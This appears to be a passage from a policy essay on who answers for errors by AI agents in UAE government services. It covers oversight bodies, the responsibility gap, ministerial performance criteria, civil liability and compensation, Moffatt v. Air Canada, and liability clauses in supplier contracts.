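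In June 2025 the government announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in 2026. The system would not vote or replace ministers, according to *The UAE has much to gain from an AI-enabled government adviser* (2025), an opinion article in The National. Since only ministers would vote, they would remain collectively responsible for Cabinet policy, even when the system first suggested it.

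The Federal National Council has 40 members, half appointed by the emirates' rulers and half chosen by an electoral college. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the constitution, a minister must answer members' questions, and the Council can debate any general subject unless the Cabinet objects that the debate would harm the federation's highest interests. If the Cabinet rejects one of the Council's recommendations, it has to give reasons. The Council can question and judge ministers, but it has little power to impose consequences because it can't remove them. A member could still ask Al Olama for figures on the control tower's work, and he would have to reply.

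The Federal National Council normally discusses bills before they become law, but it often doesn't get to. The laws on tax procedures, civil procedure, data protection and civil liability are all decree-laws, which the President can issue with the Cabinet's agreement when the Supreme Council isn't in session. The Federal National Council is told about them afterwards. If the planned law on AI in health care were also a decree-law, the Federal National Council's members would have no vote on its liability rules before they applied.

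The UAE Accountability Authority may be the best placed of these bodies to examine agents. It replaced the Supreme Audit Institution in 2023 and reports to the President, so the ministers it audits don't control it. Its performance audits can cover what a programme achieves as well as what it costs. An auditor could ask a ministry for its agents' error rate in a random sample and the average time it takes to correct a mistake. The official accounts of the project's launch in April and its framework in May mention no role for the authority, though it can use its general powers without being invited. If it reported its findings only to the President, ministers might face consequences, but the engineer would not learn from the findings.

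The courts are the only forum in the table that the engineer has a right to use. He can sue the ministry, but under the constitution only the Supreme Council can ask the Federal Supreme Court to call the minister to account for official acts.

Press scrutiny is weaker than in many countries. The 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime makes it an offence to spread false news online or publish material that damages the reputation of state institutions, so a reporter who heard about 40 wrongly suspended engineers would have to be very sure of the story. Much of the coverage of the project comes straight from the government. The state news agency, WAM, supplied Aletihad's account of Al Gergawi's speech in May and its *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026), a report on the July meeting at which Sheikh Mansour's council reviewed ministries'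 plans.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias thought that with some machines there may be nobody to hold responsible. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) he discussed machines that learn, whose makers and operators can no longer predict what they will do. Applied to the engineer's case, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had control over what led to it.
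2. The officials who deployed the agent could not foresee or control its decision to suspend this engineer.
3. The agent cannot be responsible, because it can't owe anyone an explanation or suffer a penalty.
4. So nobody is responsible for the suspension.

The first premise is attractive because it protects people from being blamed for bad luck. The second is more plausible for agents, which choose their own steps, than for software that applies fixed rules.

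One reply rejects the first premise for people who hold an office. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a ship's captain, whose job makes him responsible for the ship's safety. A captain asleep in his cabin when the ship hits a rock still has to explain how he chose and instructed the officer on watch. Ministers are in a similar position under Article 64. This reply works well for political and managerial responsibility, which mostly consist of explaining and putting things right, but less well for moral blame, since it would be unfair to blame a captain who had done everything properly.

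The other reply disputes the second premise. Officials can't predict which engineer will lose his licence, but they can test the agent on 1,000 old files and learn that it gets about ten of them wrong. They also choose its powers, its launch date and the error rate at which they will withdraw it. They therefore control the agent's deployment and can foresee its consequences in total, if not one by one. In the licensing case, they could have foreseen that some record would be missing or misspelt. They still chose to let the agent suspend people when it could have asked the university instead.

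This second reply seems right to me in most cases a ministry is likely to face, but it has a limit.

Suppose the supplier changed the model without warning, and the agent began to misread degrees that it had read correctly for a year. Officials who had tested the agent, monitored it and stopped it quickly would have done everything anyone could ask of them. Perhaps no one would be morally responsible for the harm, but the engineer could still be compensated, because the law can make a ministry pay without finding anyone to blame.

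In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish gaps in blame from gaps in public accountability, where citizens can't get an explanation from the officials who exercise power over them. Paying the engineer 30,000 dirhams would not close the second kind of gap, because he would still not know why the agent had the power to suspend him.

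### The employee nearest the agent

People who have been harmed often want someone to blame, and they may pick the wrong person if nobody is obviously at fault. Madeleine Elish, an American anthropologist, described this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame, even with little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

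One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but much of the public discussion focused more on these than on how automation had left them unprepared.

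In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not merely a scapegoat. They also criticised Uber for not guarding against the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

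In a UAE ministry, the person most exposed to blame would be the officer whose name is on the approval. If she had 140 files to finish that day and saw only the agent's summaries, an inquiry that examined only her approval would miss the manager who set her workload. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), by technology executive Tony Bader, describes a similar position in business, where the person who approves has the authority to choose but "less control over how the choice was formed".

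A ministry could protect the officer by keeping a record of her workload, what the screen showed her and any warning she had sent her managers. The same record would be evidence against her if she had approved a refusal without opening a file she had ample time to read.

### What officials have said about judgment and accountability

The most direct statement found from a UAE official on responsibility for AI decisions came from Dubai's government, not the federal one. Abdullah Al Falasi, who heads the emirate's human resources department, told a forum that AI "cannot replace human judgement or assume responsibility for decisions", as reported in Gulf News' *DGHR forum explores how Agentic AI is transforming jobs, public-sector decision-making*. His department also presented a white paper on governing agents in human resources. The paper is a reference framework that covers transparency and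 accountability, and it deals with systems that affect the government's own staff.

In October, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement published a report on what it calls the paradox of the lighter workforce. As AI takes over routine work, people make fewer decisions, but each one has greater consequences, Al Ittihad reported. This is plausible. An officer who used to handle 50 simple renewals and two difficult refusals a day might now handle 20 refusals. Her job would be harder, and her mistakes on a tired or careless day would hurt more people.

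Ruba Al Hassan, director general of strategic affairs and foresight at the Department of Government Enablement (Al Jundi, *Report Predicts AI to Reshape Recruitment by 2040*), made a similar case the next month. In *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier*, Al Hassan (2026) argued that maintaining human judgment and accountability is essential to preserving trust. The department had already connected accountability with training in its *ADG Digital Strategy Update 2025*, which reported that more than 95% of the emirate's roughly 30,000 government employees had completed AI training and described the aim as serving the public while "preserving human oversight and accountability".

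Federal leaders have been less specific. When he announced the project, Sheikh Mohammed called "People come first" the one principle that had not changed. The strategy track's phrase "human leads, AI enables" is closer to a statement about control.

These officials agree that responsibility stays with people, but none of them says which people, and the engineer needs to know. Shargil Ahmad, a partner at the consulting firm Deloitte, told Al Hammadi that government officials will remain accountable for how government operates. His colleague Mike Horseman wanted rules on what an agent may do, when it needs human approval and how it records its decisions. Those rules would help identify the responsible official by showing who gave the agent a power and who was supposed to check its use. Pagar's proposal to name an owner for every system would do so more directly.

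### How the government assesses ministers

The federal government has been much more specific about who answers for slow adoption than about who answers for harm. Under the April announcement, it will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities during the two years on their ability to adopt the change, speed in applying the new standards, understanding of the technology, and skill in using AI to create new ways of working. Dubai Media Office's account of the criteria doesn't mention errors, appeals or harm.

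Other measures come closer to covering harm or errors. The government plans to extend the project in phases, based on "continuous performance and impact assessment", and harm is one kind of impact. Each entity's team sets its own indicators, which could include errors, and any serious measurement of the November accuracy target could include them too. But searches found no published indicator for successful appeals or harm to the public, and no rule that lowers a minister's assessment if an agent makes many mistakes.

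The November strategy sets a lower speed target than the one announced in May, but this may not be a retreat, because the two targets cover different work. The May goal was to make complex decisions ten times as fast. The November strategy aims to cut the time for government operations and for developing strategies by at least 50%, Gokulan reported, which would make them at least twice as fast.

#### The case for urgency

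Officials have a serious argument for moving quickly. In his May speech, Al Gergawi cited global studies in which AI raised productivity by more than 40% in some sectors. He said it would help the UAE reach its 2031 target of a 3-trillion-dirham economy (about $817 billion) early. He also said AI gives people time for their families, businesses and ideas. In November, Sheikh Mohammed told the public they would be able to spend their time on work instead of paperwork, and set a goal of making the government the fastest and most efficient, Al Bayan reported. A fixed deadline may be the only way to get dozens of ministries to change at once.

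Delay also hurts people. Someone who waits ten days for a work permit that could have come in one may lose nine days' pay, and nobody will record the delay as an error. If ministries were held accountable only for mistakes, they would have an incentive to do nothing.

The trade-off between speed and accuracy depends on the service. For example, two ministries might each make 1,000 decisions a day. Their officers take ten days per decision and get 2% wrong, while an agent takes one day. Ministry A launches its agent on day 90 with an error rate of 3%. Ministry B tests its agent until day 150 and launches it with an error rate of 1%.

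| From day 90 to day 365 | Ministry A | Ministry B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by officers | 0 | 1,200 |
| Wrong decisions by the agent | 8,250 | 2,150 |
| All wrong decisions | 8,250 | 3,350 |
| Extra days that applicants waited | 0 | 540,000 |

Ministry A would do better in an assessment of speed. Ministry B's applicants waited 540,000 more days in total, but 4,900 fewer of them received a wrong decision. B's delay was worthwhile if the average mistake does more harm than about 110 days of waiting. Wrongly losing a residence permit surely does, though a mistake over a parking permit probably doesn't. Ministry A would rank higher under the April criteria in both cases.

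#### What a fairer assessment could count

Adding the number of complaints to a minister's assessment could make things worse, because the easiest way to reduce complaints is to make them harder to file. Counting the errors a ministry reports would similarly reward it for not looking for them. A better assessment would use the share of appeals that succeed and an error rate from a random sample that the audit body or another outsider checks. The government could then give no credit for adopting an agent until the agent's error rate was no higher than that of the officers it replaced.

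This would also protect cautious officials. A director general who postponed a launch could point to the error rate, and a superior who overruled her would have to take responsibility for doing so.

### Compensation from the state

The engineer's claim for 30,000 dirhams depends on the general law of civil liability, which changed in mid-2026. Until then, the Civil Transactions Law of 1985 required anyone who harmed another person to make good the harm. A court could also order an employer to pay for harm that a subordinate caused at work. People in control of machinery, or of things that needed special care, were liable for the damage these caused unless they could not have avoided it.

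If an officer approved the suspension, the rule on subordinates fits well, and the ministry pays for the officer's mistake. That rule fits an agent badly because a subordinate is a person. The rule on machinery is attractive because it doesn't require a person to be at fault, but it was meant for things like cranes and chemicals. It is doubtful whether a court would extend it to software that injured no one and only changed a database entry.

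A new Civil Transactions Law, Federal Decree-Law No. 25 of 2025, replaced the old one on 1 June 2026 (White & Case, *Rewriting the foundations*). It keeps many established principles but changes how courts assess compensation (Chambers, *UAE Civil Transactions Law*). Interesse's *The UAE's New Civil Code Explained* describes "expanded liability rules". These are guides for companies and investors, and Chambers' list of the most significant changes is mostly about contracts and doesn't mention AI. The old rules are therefore a reasonable starting point, but the engineer's lawyer would have to check each one against the new Arabic text. There was no official English translation as of summer 2026 (Ikram and Parlascino, 2026, *The UAE's New Civil Code*).

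The government launched its first four agents on 20 May, 12 days before the new law took effect, so the 1985 law would probably govern any harm they caused during that time.

When people seek compensation for an unlawful government decision, UAE courts generally look for fault, harm and a causal link between the two. The engineer may be able to show fault without explaining how the agent works. If a court annuls the suspension because the reason given for it was false, the ruling would be strong evidence that the ministry was at fault. He could also argue that officials were at fault for letting an agent suspend licences after a search returned no results. The causal link could be harder to prove, because the ministry might argue that the contractor would have replaced him anyway. A letter from the contractor would help him answer that argument.

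Many losses are too small for a court case. If an agent's mistake costs each of 5,000 people 300 dirhams, the total is 1.5 million dirhams, but hardly any of them will sue. A ministry that has traced everyone affected could pay each of them a fixed sum. This would be cheaper than 5,000 court cases, and the ministry's managers would see what the fault had cost.

#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small Canadian case shows how an organisation might try to avoid responsibility for its AI. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

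In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave a customer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt, the customer, should have known to trust one part of the site over another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

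The decision doesn't bind other Canadian courts, let alone those in the UAE. It also concerned a private company whose chatbot gave wrong information, while a ministry's agent might exercise a legal power. Its reasoning is still persuasive for mira. If the assistant told Grace that she had 60 days to renew her permit when she had only 30, she would have no more reason than Moffatt to doubt it. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, but a customer who speaks to mira may have no record unless the government gives her one.

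### What the technology partners answer for

The ministry may want its supplier to pay some of the compensation. Whether it can make the supplier pay depends largely on the contract, and very little is public about the contracts behind the November partnerships.

On 27 November the government announced the first 17 partners for FedAI and nine partners for its training programme. Ata listed the nine training partners: Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. Faisal also named Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle as FedAI partners. These companies have more commercial reason to teach employees how to use an agent than when to switch one off.

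Neither announcement states the price of the work, how long it will last, what standards it must meet or who pays if it goes wrong. Searches found no published contract with any of the partners. The reports don't establish that every partner has a contract to supply working agents, since "partner" could also mean a company that has agreed to offer its products on the platform.

Technology contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability, which could leave the ministry paying for harm the supplier caused. Suppose 40 engineers each lose 30,000 dirhams, a total of 1.2 million. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of 400,000 dirhams, the ministry has to cover the other 800,000 even if the supplier was entirely at fault. The limit need not reduce what the engineers receive, because the ministry can pay them first and then dispute the supplier's share.

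That argument may be hard to win when several companies have contributed. The model's supplier could blame the instructions a consultant wrote, and the consultant could blame the university's database. Gokulan reported that FedAI will also let federal entities share technology. If one ministry built the search tool and another used it to suspend engineers, the two might disagree about which should pay. The simplest rule would require the ministry that made the decision to compensate the person harmed, and leave it to recover the money from the others.

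To recover losses from a supplier, a ministry would need a contract that requires the supplier to warn it before changing a model, report faults within a fixed time, and let auditors see the relevant logs. Without notice of model changes, officials could hardly foresee the faults they would later have to explain. The ministry would also need the right to end the contract without losing its records.

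European law is about to give some victims a direct claim against suppliers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive is limited to death, injury, property damage and data loss, so an engineer in Europe who lost only a job would still have to rely on other law.

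The UAE could publish the main terms of its contracts without revealing trade secrets. The UK publishes many government contracts with the commercially sensitive parts blacked out. For each FedAI partner, the public would mainly need to know what it supplies, who can inspect its work and how much it must pay if its product causes harm.
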